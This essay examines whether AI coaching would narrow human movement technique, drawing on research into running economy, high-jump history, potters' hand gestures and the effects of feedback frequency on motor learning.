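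In the throwing example, many throws reach the target, but they have different advantages and some are easier to repeat. The low throw arrives about 0.3 seconds sooner, which helps if an opponent might intercept it, and the high throw clears a taller obstacle. A thrower who can also adjust the speed can throw at 45 degrees and about 9.9 metres per second. This throw needs the least speed and is the least affected by errors in angle. If the angle is 2 degrees off, the ball falls only about 2 centimetres short, whereas the same error with the low throw makes it miss by 11 to 16 centimetres.

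### Does each runner have a best stride?

Running is a good test of individual differences because researchers can measure how well a technique works. One measure is running economy, the amount of oxygen a person uses at a given speed. A more economical runner uses less.

The classic experiment is Cavanagh and Williams's *The effect of stride length variation on oxygen uptake during distance running* (1982). Ten fit recreational runners first got used to a treadmill by running for 30 minutes a day on five days at seven minutes per mile. The researchers noted each runner's chosen stride length. On two further days, they had the runners shorten and lengthen their strides by up to 20% of leg length.

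Every runner had a stride length at which oxygen use was lowest, but the effect of changing stride length varied considerably between runners. On average, the shortest strides raised oxygen use by 2.6 millilitres per kilogram of body weight per minute, and the longest by 3.4. The runners' chosen strides used only 0.2 more than their best ones, or about 0.5% of the oxygen that people typically use at such a pace. The runners were already close to their optimum, either because they had found an economical stride or because their bodies had adapted to the one they used.

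*The effects of cadence changes at gas exchange threshold* (Li and Wu, 2026) reports a similar result for cadence, the number of steps per minute. Fifteen trained male runners ran at a demanding but sustainable speed, first at their own cadence and then at 90%, 95%, 105% and 110% of it in random order. Oxygen use rose by 4.51 millilitres per kilogram per minute at 90% and by 2.58 at 95%. A curve fitted to all five conditions had its lowest point at about 101% of the runner's own cadence. The runners always ran at their own cadence first, when they were freshest, so the results may exaggerate that cadence's advantage.

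Studies disagree about whether beginners naturally run with their most economical stride. De Ruiter, Verdijk and colleagues (2014) compared ten trained runners with ten men who had never trained, and found that the untrained men took about 10% fewer steps per minute than would have been most economical for them. But Experience Life reported an experiment in which Jared Ward and Iain Hunter of Brigham Young University tested 14 novices and 19 experienced runners with five different strides and found that both groups were most efficient at their natural stride.

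Coaches often try to correct uneconomical runners, but they may not be able to identify them. Outside's *Don’t Judge a Runner’s Efficiency by Their Stride* describes a study, led by Robbie Cochrum of Tennessee State University, in which 121 coaches watched one-minute videos of five runners and ranked them by economy. The runners' oxygen use at the same speed varied widely, from 40.2 to 49.4 millilitres per kilogram per minute. Only 6% of the coaches ranked three runners correctly, and another 12% ranked two correctly. Random guessing would have done slightly better, with about 8% getting three right and 17% getting two. Coaches with more experience or higher qualifications did no better than the rest.

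There were only five runners, so one or two who ran better than they looked could have misled nearly everybody. Still, the coaches mostly looked for sensible things, such as short, quick steps and little bounce.

Software can measure those things far more exactly than a coach can see them, but exact measurement doesn't solve the problem. *The Relationship Between Running Biomechanics and Running Economy* (Van Hooren, Jukic and colleagues, 2024) combined 51 studies with 1,115 participants. Runners who bounced less tended to be more economical, with a correlation of 0.35 between bounce and oxygen use, and a higher cadence went with slightly lower oxygen use, at −0.20. Squaring these correlations shows that bounce accounts for about 12% of the differences in economy and cadence for about 4%. Whether runners landed on the heel or further forward made no clear difference. In two earlier studies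 that the paper cites, combinations of three features explained 39% and 54% of the differences, which still leaves much of the variation unexplained. Van Hooren and colleagues point out that wearable devices that coach a single feature often assume that one economical technique suits all runners.

The best-known cadence target for runners is 180 steps per minute. *The Heel-Strike Fallacy and Cadence Beliefs in Distance Running*, a review by Patoz, Gindre and colleagues (2026), traces it to observations of competitive runners, who averaged close to 180. Coaches turned that average into a recommendation, and wearable devices that report cadence in real time made it easy to follow. Yet endurance runners typically take 150 to 210 steps per minute, depending on their speed, build, shoes and the ground. If everyone on a training run followed the target, they would all run at almost the same cadence,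 and many would move away from the cadence at which they use the least energy.

The best technique also depends on the aim. Patoz and colleagues describe computer simulations used to find the best way for a runner's foot to land under 44 different definitions of "best". Landing on the heel was best most often, including under several definitions based on energy use or peak forces in the joints. Landing further forward was best under others, such as spreading the load evenly among the muscles. A developer who chooses a reference technique for runners is therefore also choosing which aim they should pursue.

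### Can anyone identify an athlete's own best technique?

Glazier and Mehdizadeh examined three ways of finding a personal reference for each learner, which would be the obvious remedy, and found none of them convincing.

Researchers usually compare athletes with one another. In one study of fast bowlers in cricket, four features of technique, including a quick run-up and a straight front knee, accounted for 74% of the differences in ball speed. But a pattern across a group need not hold for each member, so a bowler who straightens the knee may not bowl faster. Some bowlers may be unable to make the change, and it may injure others. Several elite fast bowlers lack some or all of these features.

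A researcher can instead study one athlete over many attempts and see which turn out best. But practised athletes repeat themselves closely, so their attempts cover only a narrow range of techniques, within which performance hardly changes. The researcher learns nothing about techniques the athlete has never tried. Cavanagh and Williams could see the individual curves in their experiment only because they made runners take strides the runners would not have chosen.

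Computer simulation avoids this problem by modelling the athlete's body and searching for the movement that gives the best result. Glazier and Mehdizadeh discuss a simulation of a teenage bowler who bowled at 35.3 metres per second. The model predicted that a better technique could increase that speed by up to 22%, making the teenager one of the fastest bowlers in history. It did not show whether the teenager could learn the technique, or whether bowling with a straighter front leg would damage their back.

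Athletes also have habits from years of practice, and a technique very different from their old one may never become reliable, especially under competitive pressure. *In search of sports biomechanics' holy grail* concludes that simulation is unlikely to identify the best technique for each athlete in most sports skills in the near future.

These are reasons to doubt that anyone can calculate a person's best technique, but they aren't evidence that it doesn't exist. They also apply less to simple features such as stride length, which a laboratory can vary on its own while measuring the energy used. *Effect of step length optimization on the aerobic demand of running* (1994) reports a trial with nine runners whose natural steps were uneconomical. Their best step length was shorter than their usual one by about 10% of leg length on average. For three weeks they trained on a treadmill five days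 a week, alternating five minutes of sound and visual feedback with five minutes without. The feedback was set to each runner's own best step length. Compared with three similar runners who trained without feedback, the nine moved closer to their optimum and used markedly less oxygen when running freely. The control group was tiny, but the trial shows that a machine can change technique without setting everyone the same target.

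### When a standard technique helps

Some techniques are worse for nearly everyone. Stiff-legged landings are one example. Biryukova and Sirotkina recount another, which Bernstein found in 1923 when he compared two ways of swinging a hammer. In one, the upper arm lifts out to the side, and in the other the whole arm stays in a vertical plane. The sideways stroke made better use of the deltoid, the strongest muscle of the shoulder, and gave the hammer more speed for less arm movement. The vertical stroke also lost energy in a recoil. Most beginners who use the vertical stroke would probably hammer better if they switched to the sideways one.

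A standard can also help a learner for whom it isn't the best technique, as long as it is closer to their optimum than what they do now. Suppose a runner uses the least oxygen at 170 steps per minute, and the extra oxygen used at any other cadence rises with the square of its distance from 170. A novice with this optimum who takes 155 steps per minute would gain from the 180 rule, because moving from 15 steps away to 10 cuts the extra oxygen by more than half. An experienced runner with the same optimum who already takes 168 would lose, because moving from 2 steps away to 10 makes the extra oxygen 25 times as large.

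The extra energy needed may be small in both cases, since Cavanagh and Williams's runners used little more energy when their stride differed slightly from their best. The calculation still suggests that a fixed reference is most useful at the start and should matter less as a learner improves. A fixed reference also gives beginners something definite to try when they may not yet be able to judge which technique suits them. Some coaches instead add variation to practice so that learners can discover their own solutions.

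### The Fosbury flop

A standard technique can be the best anyone knows without being the best possible. In the early 1960s, most leading high jumpers used the straddle, in which the jumper crosses the bar face down. Dick Fosbury, a schoolboy in Oregon, could not master it. He went back to the old-fashioned scissors jump, in which the legs go over one after the other, and gradually leaned further back. In a single competition in 1963 he improved his personal best by about 15 centimetres, to 1.78 metres. Eventually he was crossing the bar head first and on his back.

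A high jumper has to raise the body's centre of mass, the average position of all its mass. When the back arches over the bar, the head and legs hang below it, so the centre of mass can pass slightly under the bar while the body goes over. Landing on the back or neck in a pit of sand or sawdust would have been dangerous, but schools and colleges were beginning to install deep foam mats. The best technique changed partly because the equipment changed, much as the best way to lay bricks changed when Gilbreth altered the mortar.

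At Oregon State University, Fosbury's coach, Berny Wagner, at first had him keep practising an older style. When Fosbury set a university record of 2.08 metres his own way, Wagner stopped this and began filming the new technique and teaching it to younger jumpers. In 1968 Fosbury won the Olympic title with a jump of 2.24 metres.

The straddle stayed in use for years after the flop appeared. At the 1972 Olympics, 28 of the 40 men in the high jump used the flop, but the winner used the straddle, and Vladimir Yashchenko set a world record with the straddle as late as 1978. Variation among jumpers therefore rose when Fosbury introduced his technique and fell as others adopted it. Today almost every elite jumper uses the flop, so competition narrowed technique without any AI coach.

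An AI coach built from recordings of the best jumpers of 1963 would have marked most of Fosbury's jump as an error. Measuring the height of the bar as well would not have changed that judgement if the coach compared him with the best straddle jumpers, who could clear far more than his 1.78 metres. The coach would have had to compare Fosbury with his own earlier results to detect that he had beaten his previous best, which was the sign that he should keep using the flop.

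## Do craft apprentices copy their masters' movements?

High jumpers took up the flop because it won competitions. Craft techniques usually spread more slowly, through apprentices who work for years beside someone more skilled. These apprentices also have a reference, their teacher. If they ended up moving exactly as their masters do, an AI coach could hardly make technique more uniform than workshops already do. Researchers have studied this by filming expert potters as they make the same pot.

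### How workshops teach

In *Situated Learning* (1991), the anthropologist Jean Lave and the education researcher Etienne Wenger argued that apprentices learn mainly by taking part in real work. Apprentices begin with small, peripheral jobs and move towards harder ones, a process Lave and Wenger called legitimate peripheral participation. In one of their examples, apprentice tailors in Liberia started at the end of the production process, sewing on buttons and hemming cuffs. Later they learned to sew the pieces of a garment together, and only then to cut them out. By that time they had handled many finished garments, and their early mistakes had done little damage, because a badly sewn button is easier to replace than badly cut cloth.

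Tasks like these leave much of an apprentice's technique unspecified. A master can reject a crooked hem without caring how the apprentice held the needle. But apprentices need to see skilled people at work. Lave and Wenger also describe trainee butchers in American supermarkets, some of whom spent their days at a wrapping machine where they could not watch the experienced butchers cut meat.

Trevor Marchand, another anthropologist, studied apprenticeship by labouring with minaret builders in Yemen and mud masons in Mali, and later by training as a woodworker in London. In *Muscles, Morals and Mind* (2008), he describes all three crafts as taught largely without words. Apprentices watched, imitated and practised, and they picked up attitudes to the work along with the movements.

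Pottery teachers ask for some direct copying. Glushkova and Manitsaris report in *Gesture Recognition Technologies for Gestural Know-how Management* that teachers often have beginners mime the movements before touching clay, to help them remember where the hands go. The teacher then watches the learner practise, warns of mistakes, suggests corrections and judges the result. Gandon, Nonaka and colleagues (2020) report in *Traditional craftspeople are not copycats* that potters in several communities encourage apprentices to watch their hand positions closely and reproduce them.

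The material provides feedback as well. *Hybrid Craft Training in Vocational Education* (Crescenzo, Arnaud and colleagues, 2026) lists sight, heat, touch and sound among the signals that craft apprentices learn to use. These signals rarely show how to fix a mistake. When a clay wall collapses, the apprentice knows that something went wrong but still has to work out what to change.

### Why an apprentice cannot copy everything

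The philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up tacit skill in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966): "we can know more than we can tell". His best-known example, from an earlier book, is riding a bicycle. A rider who starts to fall to one side steers to that side. At speed *v* and a steady lean of angle *θ*, the radius of the curve must be about *v*² / (*g* tan *θ*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For a lean of 10 degrees, the radius is about 14 metres at 5 metres per second and less than 4 metres at half that speed. Cyclists do this without knowing the formula, and learning it would not help anyone to ride.

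Polanyi thought that apprentices acquire such skills by watching and imitating a master, and even pick up rules the master could not state. Gandon and colleagues think imitation can teach only part of a skill. An apprentice potter can see where the master's hands are, but not the pressure that shapes the clay. Apprentices therefore have to discover the right pressure for themselves, and different people may find different ways of applying it. If this is correct, the tacit part of a skill helps to keep technique varied, because nobody can copy it exactly.

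*The neural underpinnings of repeated skill transfer in human cultural evolution* describes an experiment in which people passed on simple flint knapping along chains of learners. Learners in chains that included teaching, especially teaching with speech, acquired more skill than those who had to reverse-engineer the method. Apprentices clearly gain a good deal from their teachers, but it is harder to tell how much of the teacher's own technique they keep.

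### Seven potters and the same money-bank

Gandon and colleagues filmed seven expert potters in a village in Uttar Pradesh, in northern India. Four were from a Hindu workshop of Prajapati potters, and three were from a Muslim workshop of Multani Kumhar potters. The Prajapati potters spin a heavy wheel by hand with a stick, and the Multani Kumhar potters kick a lighter one. Both groups use the same grey clay and sell similar pots in the same market. Each potter made five pots of each of three familiar types, using as much clay as he liked. The only type that all seven made was the money-bank, a closed pot for saving coins.

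Each time a potter's hands had reshaped the clay, the researchers traced its outline from the video. The first outline shows the clay after the potter has centred and hollowed it, and the last shows the finished pot. The researchers converted each outline into numbers and removed differences in size, so that only shape remained.

They then compared two predictions. If the potters had learned by copying a model their community shared, the differences between potters should be about as small as the differences among one potter's own pots, from the first outline to the last. If each potter had developed his own technique through practice, the potters should differ most at the beginning and grow more alike as the clay approached the shape customers expect.

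The second prediction was much closer. For the money-bank, the identity of the potter explained 76% of the variation in shape at the start of forming and 55% at the end. The table gives the results for every type of pot.

| Pot | Potters | Variation explained by the potter's identity, at the start | In the finished pot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money-bank | All seven | 76% | 55% |
| Money-bank | Four Prajapati | 65% | 41% |
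| Money-bank | Three Multani Kumhar | 65% | 53% |
| Handiya | Four Prajapati | 58% | 39% |
| Kullar | Four Prajapati | 24% | 40% |
| Handi | Three Multani Kumhar | 61% | 38% |
| Kulfi | Three Multani Kumhar | 57% | 43% |

These percentages are somewhat too high, because each potter made only five pots of each type. Even if the seven potters had not differed at all, their identity would have explained about 18% of the variation by chance. The standard correction lowers the money-bank figures to about 71% and 45%, which does not change the conclusion. The kullar is a real exception, because its 24% at the start is close to what chance would produce, so nobody could reliably tell the four potters apart by their hollowed clay.

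The potters' shapes did converge. Gandon and colleagues measured how far each outline was from the group's average shape, because a falling percentage could also mean that each potter had become less consistent. This distance shrank between the start and the finished pot for all five types, including the kullar.

The potters shaped their pots in very different ways. After two gestures, one Multani Kumhar potter always had a large, round-bottomed shape with a wide opening, which he then closed from the top. At the same stage, a Prajapati potter had something close to a cylinder, which he gradually rounded out. The fastest potter took 61 seconds on average and used five or six gestures, while the slowest took 156 seconds and used eight to twelve. Pot size did not explain the difference in time. An AI coach that scored duration would give these two men very different scores, although both were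 experts making the same product for the same customers.

These differences are strong evidence against exact copying of a shared model, but weaker evidence against each man having once copied his own teacher. The researchers did not identify most of the potters' teachers, and potters with different teachers would differ even if each had copied faithfully. However, one father and son took part, and they also differed. The son made a tall barrel where the father made his near-cylinder. Most of the potters had also been working for many years, so some may have copied at first and diverged later.

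The clay's outline is also only indirect evidence of a potter's gestures, because two potters could hold their hands the same way and still produce different outlines by pressing differently.

### A father, two sons and 31 hand positions

A second study, *Assessing the influence of culture on craft skills* by Gandon, Nonaka and colleagues (2020), looks at the hands themselves. They filmed five expert potters in Bhaktapur, Nepal, who each made fifteen pots. The five were a father, his two sons and two of the sons' uncles. Everyone used the same wheel and the same sort of clay, so differences in equipment cannot explain the results.

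The researchers identified 31 hand positions and compared them with a catalogue of 84 they had already recorded among French and Indian potters. Fourteen were in the catalogue. Of the other 17, ten were used by at least two of the Nepalese potters, five were used by only one potter each, and two appeared only once in the whole experiment.

Apprenticeship had clearly shaped how the five potters worked. They all used a core of twelve positions, six of which, including the two they used most often, were missing from the French and Indian catalogue. Because the potters were relatives, the study cannot show whether these habits are common in Bhaktapur or particular to one family. Either way, the men are unlikely to have invented them independently.

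Even so, the father and his sons worked differently. The father used 25 different positions over the experiment and averaged about 60 seconds and 21 gestures per pot. One son needed 35 seconds and 13 gestures. The other used 15 different positions, the fewest of anyone. The order of movements also differed between the men. The longest sequence shared by two recordings was much longer when the same man had made both pots than when different men had.

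Some of the "individual" positions may be more common than they seem, because there were only five potters and a sixth might have used them too. The differences in speed and in the order of movements do not depend on that classification.

Gandon and colleagues suggest that the way masters teach affects how varied a community's technique becomes. Apprentices given more freedom would develop more varied movements, while masters who insisted on exact reproduction would pass on a fixed set of hand positions. The study did not test this idea, but it matters for AI coaching because an error band also enforces reproduction, and software applies it more consistently than any master could.

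### Every workshop has a house style

Apprenticeship also makes people alike, and a larger experiment shows how much. In *Cultural attraction in pottery practice*, Nonaka, Gandon and colleagues (2024) showed nine French, six Prajapati and six Multani Kumhar potters pictures of four shapes that none of them normally made, and asked for faithful copies with the thinnest possible walls. Each potter made forty pots, five of each shape with 0.75 kilograms of clay and five with 2.25 kilograms.

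The three communities produced recognisably different pots, although they all copied the same pictures. For the vase, the hardest shape, most French potters began with a flat disc and kept the clay widest at the bottom, and their finished vases tended to have wider bases. The Prajapati potters pulled the clay up into a tall barrel, then lowered and widened it. With the larger amount of clay, the Multani Kumhar potters took 97 seconds on average, the French 156 and the Prajapati 206.

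Individual potters within each community also differed, both in the sequence of shapes they gave the clay and in the finished pot. Each potter tended to start from much the same hollowed shape, whatever they were making. Again, potters differed from one another most at the start and least at the end.

The differences between communities may not come only from teaching. The French potters used electric wheels, the Prajapati potters stick-driven wheels and the Multani Kumhar potters kick-wheels, and a wheel that slows down quickly may require a different way of working. Nonaka and colleagues accept that a community's habits can come from its tools and surroundings as well as from imitation. An AI coach could remove differences that come from custom more easily than those that come from the wheel.

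AI coaching should therefore be compared with its realistic alternative, a tradition that has norms but leaves room for personal variation, rather than with a world where everyone develops their technique freely. However, technique also varies between traditions, and that variation might be lost if everyone learned from one program.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that three workshops of equal size average −3, 0 and 3 on some measure of technique, and that the variance among the potters in each workshop is 4. The differences between the workshops add 6, so the variance across all the potters is 10. Now suppose that the potters all learn from the same AI coach, which allows as much variation as the old masters did but has a single reference for all of them. The variance in each workshop is still 4, but all three workshops now have the same average, so the variance across all the potters falls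 from 10 to 4. A researcher who studied only one workshop would find no change in variance.

### What expert stone knappers share

Research on stone knapping gives some support to the idea that experts are more alike in how well they control the result than in how they move. In *Tool use ability depends on understanding of functional dynamics*, Parry, Dietrich and Bril (2014) recorded people with different levels of experience as they struck flakes from a stone. Success was not associated with any particular division of the work between the joints of the arm. Skilled knappers stood out for how well they controlled the blow's energy, angle and point of impact.

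Parry and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which knappers used hammers of different weights. The energy of a blow is half the hammer's mass times the square of its speed, so a hammer half as heavy has to move about 41% faster to deliver the same energy. Only the experts kept the energy constant. With a lighter hammer, they used a longer swing so that gravity supplied more of the energy, while less experienced people used more muscular force. An AI coach with a fixed target for swing length would have marked the experts' adjustment as an error.

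This agrees with the recordings that Biryukova and Sirotkina describe, in which the best knappers used the widest variety of joint movements. But these studies compare people of different skill levels, not apprentices with their own masters, so they provide less evidence than the pottery studies about what passes from one generation to the next.

### What sensors miss

An AI coach for a craft needs recordings of craftspeople, but the recordings can leave out much of their skill. In *Capture, modeling and recognition of expert technical gestures*, Manitsaris, Glushkova and colleagues recorded two potters, one from northern Greece and one from the French Riviera, who each made five bowls while wearing a suit with eleven motion sensors. After training on one example of each gesture, their software almost always correctly identified which gesture a potter was making.

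The suit recorded how the arms, palms, back and head turned, but not the fingers or the pressure on the clay. Two of the French potter's gestures differed mainly in whether he shaped the bowl with his bare hands or with a tool and a sponge. The software mixed them up once in twenty attempts. It had no information about the tool or the sponge, so it told the gestures apart by slight differences in how his arms moved. Manitsaris and colleagues recognised that fingers and pressure are important and planned to add both.

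Better sensors can close part of this gap. *High-resolution tactile observation makes hidden racket-control mechanisms learnable* (2026) reports a trial with 24 players of a racket sport, who all received feedback on their skill level. Half also received guidance on their movement and on force and contact. Experts' ratings of the guided group rose from 1.85 to 2.57, while the other group's rose from 1.91 to 1.96. The trial cannot separate the effects of the force data and the movement guidance, but it shows that developers can build a coach that uses information a camera would miss. An AI coach for potters might one day use pressure or the sound of a scraper on clay in the same way.

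A judgement, such as when to stop, is harder to record. Nonaka and colleagues asked for the thinnest possible walls, so each potter had to decide how close to collapse to go. The Multani Kumhar potters generally finished sooner than the others and left thicker walls. A recording shows when they stopped, but not what they felt or saw that made them stop, or how much risk of losing the pot they thought acceptable.

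Some of a craftsperson's knowledge is about other people. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins contrasts balancing on a bicycle with riding one in traffic. Balancing depends on the body, and engineers can in principle build a machine that does it. Riding in traffic also depends on conventions that differ between places and change over time, and people learn these by living among those who follow them. A potter likewise needs knowledge that motion data don't contain: which departures from the usual shape customers will enjoy, which they will take for mistakes, and which would make the pot look like a rival workshop's.

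Manitsaris and colleagues declined to test one potter's gestures against the other's because they thought each man's skill was too closely tied to his region's identity for the comparison to be meaningful. But software that uses one potter as the reference for every learner makes this kind of comparison each time it gives feedback.

*Digital Tools for Innovation in Craft Design* (2026), a report on a European project in five crafts, contrasts tools that help craftspeople share what they know with tools that standardise it. It warns that a simulator might favour ergonomic efficiency over the feel of the material. It concludes that the same motion-capture system can help share knowledge or standardise it, depending on whether craftspeople help design its use. The project did not measure anyone's technique, so the warning is a reasoned argument rather than a finding about learners.

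### Do automated craft teachers change technique?

Glushkova and Manitsaris turned the pottery recordings into a teaching system and tried it with one beginner, who mimed four gestures five times each without clay. A screen showed the difference between the learner's wrist rotation and the expert's as lines, which the learner tried to keep as thin as possible. Software trained on the expert recognised about 50% of the learner's gestures without this feedback and around 80% with it.

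The beginner used the feedback only after practising without it, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The measure of success is also a problem because it rises when the learner moves more like one particular potter, whether or not that would make a better bowl, and there was no bowl to judge. If many learners scored high on it, their wrist movements would probably have become more alike.

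*Gesture recognition and sensorimotor learning‐by‐doing of motor skills in manual professions* (Manitsaris and Glushkova, 2018) reports a larger evaluation, with eleven learners. The learners' gestures improved more when the system alerted them to errors with images or sounds than when they trained alone without it. The system again compared learners with a model of expert movement, including the distance between the hands. This is good evidence that feedback can draw learners towards a reference while they practise a craft gesture, but it doesn't show that they would keep the change after years at the wheel, where the Indian and Nepalese potters had developed such different habits.

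Other projects assessed what students understood or how they scored in course subjects, not whether they copied a technique. *CalliSense* (2025) describes a system that shows students of Chinese calligraphy how they move the brush. It helped them understand details of brush technique that they had overlooked, compared with traditional teaching, but they could understand a technique without adopting it. Crescenzo and colleagues gave French glassblowing apprentices online lessons and a virtual-reality workshop, and compared them with apprentices on the standard course. In the first phase, scores varied more among the apprentices with the digital tools. In the second, after a redesign, these apprentices did better in theory subjects and their scores varied less. The smaller variation doesn't show that their glassblowing technique narrowed, because the scores came from subjects such as technical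 drawing and safety.

Developers may also have few experts to record in rare crafts. For *Motion Capture Benchmark of Real Industrial Tasks and Traditional Crafts* (2023), researchers spent three days recording a single silk weaver in Krefeld, Germany, who worked on looms of three sizes. Comparing the looms helps researchers identify which movements depend on the machine. With only one weaver, however, they cannot tell which of the remaining movements every good weaver needs and which are this weaver's habits, so a system built on the recordings would teach both.

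No trial seems to have tested whether automated feedback narrows technique in a craft, but the method from Uttar Pradesh would suit one well. Researchers could assign some beginners to an AI coach and others to different human teachers, then film them all making several pots without feedback a few months later. From the outlines of the clay, they could measure how much the potters in each group differed from one another, after allowing for each potter's own variation. They could also compare the finished pots to see whether any loss of variety had made the pots better.

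## Do constant correction and attention to the body harm learning?

An AI coach can comment on every squat a person does, and its comments are mostly about the body. Some researchers who study how people learn movements think that such frequent feedback and attention to the body both hold learners back. If they are right, people may move well while an AI coach is correcting them but lose much of the improvement afterwards. This also affects whether technique narrows, because people's techniques stay more alike only if they keep the changes.

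### The guidance hypothesis

Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter proposed the guidance hypothesis in 1984. Feedback guides learners towards the right movement, so people who get it on every attempt improve quickly during practice. But they may come to rely on it and pay less attention to what they can see and feel. Once the feedback stops, they drift off target without noticing. Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite (1994), in *Effects of physical guidance and knowledge of results on motor learning*, summarise the idea by describing feedback as beneficial "when used to reduce error, but detrimental when relied upon".

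The hypothesis depends on a distinction between performing well and learning. Schmidt and Bjork (1992), in *New Conceptualizations of Practice*, point out that a change to practice can have lasting effects, temporary effects or both, and that nobody can tell them apart while practice continues. In their example from memory research, people who tried to recall a new name three times in a row got about 95% right during practice but only 33% half an hour later. People who dealt with four or five other names between attempts got about 43% right during practice and 41% later.

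Trainers often see their students only during practice, so they can easily choose the wrong method. Learners can misjudge methods too, and Schmidt and Bjork cite a study of keyboard skills in which people preferred the practice schedules from which they learned least. The developer of a coaching app has the same problem as these trainers if the app records only sessions in which it gave feedback.

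### Making learners wait for their results

Schmidt and Shapiro (1988), in *Optimizing Feedback Utilization in Motor Skill Training*, tested the hypothesis for the US Army, which trains soldiers to shoot where dust or smoke may hide whether they hit the target. They asked 72 students to move a slide along a track, reversing direction twice, in exactly one second. Each student made 140 practice attempts. One group saw its time on a graph after every attempt, and the other three saw theirs after every 5, 10 or 15 attempts. Everyone eventually saw all their times, so the groups differed only in how long they waited.

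During practice, the students who saw their result after every attempt did best. Their average times were about 22 milliseconds away from one second, compared with 32, 48 and 52 milliseconds for the groups that waited longer. In a test without feedback ten minutes later, the groups did not clearly differ. Two days later the order had reversed, and the students who had waited longest were the most accurate. They also improved during this test, while those who had seen their results after every attempt or every five tended to become less accurate. Schmidt and Shapiro suggest that waiting had forced students to judge their own attempts.

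A companion experiment gave much weaker support. It compared students who learned their time after every attempt with students who learned it after every third. The second group was slightly more accurate two days later, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. With only 16 people in each group, the experiment could not detect even the benefit of extra practice, since a third group that made 34 attempts instead of 102 was not significantly less accurate.

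If learning depends on detecting errors, asking learners to guess their own errors should help. In an earlier study that Schmidt and Shapiro describe, people who guessed before hearing their result kept their accuracy when the feedback stopped, while the others got worse. But the people who had guessed during practice also guessed during the test. Schmidt and Shapiro separated the effects of guessing during practice and guessing during the test, and found that guessing during practice made no significant difference ten minutes later.

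### Correcting errors that are only chance

Frequent feedback may also lead learners to correct errors that would not have recurred. Suppose a golfer aims correctly, but the putts scatter at random around the hole with variance σ². If the golfer shifts their aim after each putt to offset a fraction *k* of the last error, the variance eventually becomes 2σ² / (2 − *k*). Correcting the whole error each time doubles the variance, and correcting half of it raises the variance by a third. Corrections are useful when the aim itself is wrong, which is more likely with beginners.

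Schmidt and Shapiro found weak evidence of this effect. During practice, students who saw every result varied by about 31 milliseconds around their own average time, compared with 26 to 29 milliseconds in the other groups. The difference was not statistically significant, and it shrank once the feedback stopped.

With an error band, the coach ignores small errors, which reduces unnecessary corrections. *Does Frequent Augmented Feedback Really Degrade Learning?* (Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer, 2007) describes a golf-putting experiment that tested this with 60 people. Those who got feedback on every putt did best during practice, but those who got it only when they missed the target distance by more than 10% did best in the later tests.

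AI coaches that use error bands, such as AgentCoach and the surgical tutor ICEMS, therefore do not correct people constantly in the way that worries these researchers. But a learner who knows that the coach speaks only when an error falls outside the band can infer from silence that the movement was acceptable. If the band is around a joint angle, silence encourages the learner to keep using that angle.

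### What the pooled experiments show

In the best-known test of the guidance hypothesis, Winstein and Schmidt (1990) gave some learners feedback on every attempt and others on half of their attempts. The second group did better in a later test without feedback. But as Marschall and colleagues note, another experiment in the same paper found no harm from feedback on every attempt, and results from other studies are similarly mixed.

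Marschall and colleagues pooled 40 studies to test whether less frequent feedback generally makes practice worse and learning better. They found this pattern only in certain laboratory tasks, after extensive practice, when people were adjusting something like the speed of a movement they could already perform. Schmidt and Shapiro's slide fits these conditions much better than a beginner's first squat does.

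*Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change* reports a later, preregistered analysis of 37 studies with 1,145 people. Reducing the frequency of feedback improved results by 0.06 standard deviations in tests soon after practice and by 0.21 in delayed tests. The guidance hypothesis predicts a larger benefit in delayed tests, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Most of the eligible articles also lacked some of the necessary data.

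The largest analysis, *Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance* (McKay, Hussien and colleagues, 2021), covers 61 papers with 2,228 participants. It found no significant effect of reduced feedback, whether measured during practice, soon afterwards or in delayed tests. McKay and colleagues also concluded that the experiments were severely underpowered, meaning they had too few participants to detect the effects being studied.

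The analysis contains 75 comparisons, so the average comparison had about 30 people, or 15 in each of two groups. If reduced feedback really improves delayed results by 0.21 standard deviations, an experiment of that size has less than a 10% chance of finding a significant difference. An 80% chance would require about 360 people in each group. The experiments are therefore poor evidence for or against the claim that constant feedback harms learning.

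### Feedback during a movement and after it

An AI coach can also correct people while they are still moving, as ICEMS does. This might make them more dependent on feedback than a comment afterwards would, because they can use it to control the movement. In *Effects of self-control of feedback timing on motor learning*, Akizuki, Takeuchi and colleagues (2025) tested this with 42 young adults, who squeezed a cylinder with a force of 100, 400 and then 250 grams, for ten seconds each. During twelve practice attempts, one group watched a line on a screen that showed their force next to the target. Another group saw the same lines only after each attempt.

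People who saw the lines while squeezing were much more accurate during practice. A week later, without the screen, their average error was 11.0, compared with 6.7 for those who had seen the lines afterwards. But the first group had learned to follow a line by eye, while the second had practised squeezing without one, as the test required. The result may mainly show that people learn what they practise. That would still be a problem for someone who always squats in front of a screen and then has to lift a heavy box at work.

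People also found it more pleasant to see the lines as they squeezed, rating their frustration at 10 out of 100 on average, compared with 43 for those who had to wait. A developer who chose between the two designs by asking users which they enjoyed more might pick the one that taught them less.

Akizuki and colleagues warn against generalising from such a simple task. They cite research in which feedback during the movement helped people learn on a realistic rowing simulator, and a study of weight-shifting in which it particularly helped the less skilled. When a movement has many parts, a beginner may not be able to tell which moment a comment made afterwards refers to.

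Singers have been studied over longer periods, using software that shows them their pitch as they sing. Zhang (2026), in *Acoustic spectral feedback in vocal learning*, reviewed 36 studies of visual feedback, mostly in singing, with a median of 48 participants. In one of them, 48 adults trained for ten weeks. Those who could see their pitch did better during the training, but their scores converged with the control group's after the display was removed. Another study found a clearer long-term benefit for people who had sung less accurately at the start. Few of the studies included delayed tests, and Zhang alone selected and assessed them, so the review does not give a reliable estimate of how much singers usually retain.

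A third group in Akizuki and colleagues' experiment could choose before each attempt when to see the lines. They chose to see them while squeezing on about 61% of attempts at first, but on only 29% by the last block. A week later, they did as well as those who had always waited. In a second experiment, 17 people who chose their schedule had an average error of 4.9 a week later, compared with 8.6 for 17 others who were given the same schedule. But St Germain and colleagues found no benefit from choice in two experiments with 228 people (*Exercising choice over feedback schedules during practice is not advantageous*, 2023), so the advantage may not appear in larger trials.

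### Correcting form less often

Most of these experiments gave people knowledge of results, such as a time or a distance. A learner who gets knowledge of performance, such as a comment about a bent elbow, may depend on the coach in a different way.

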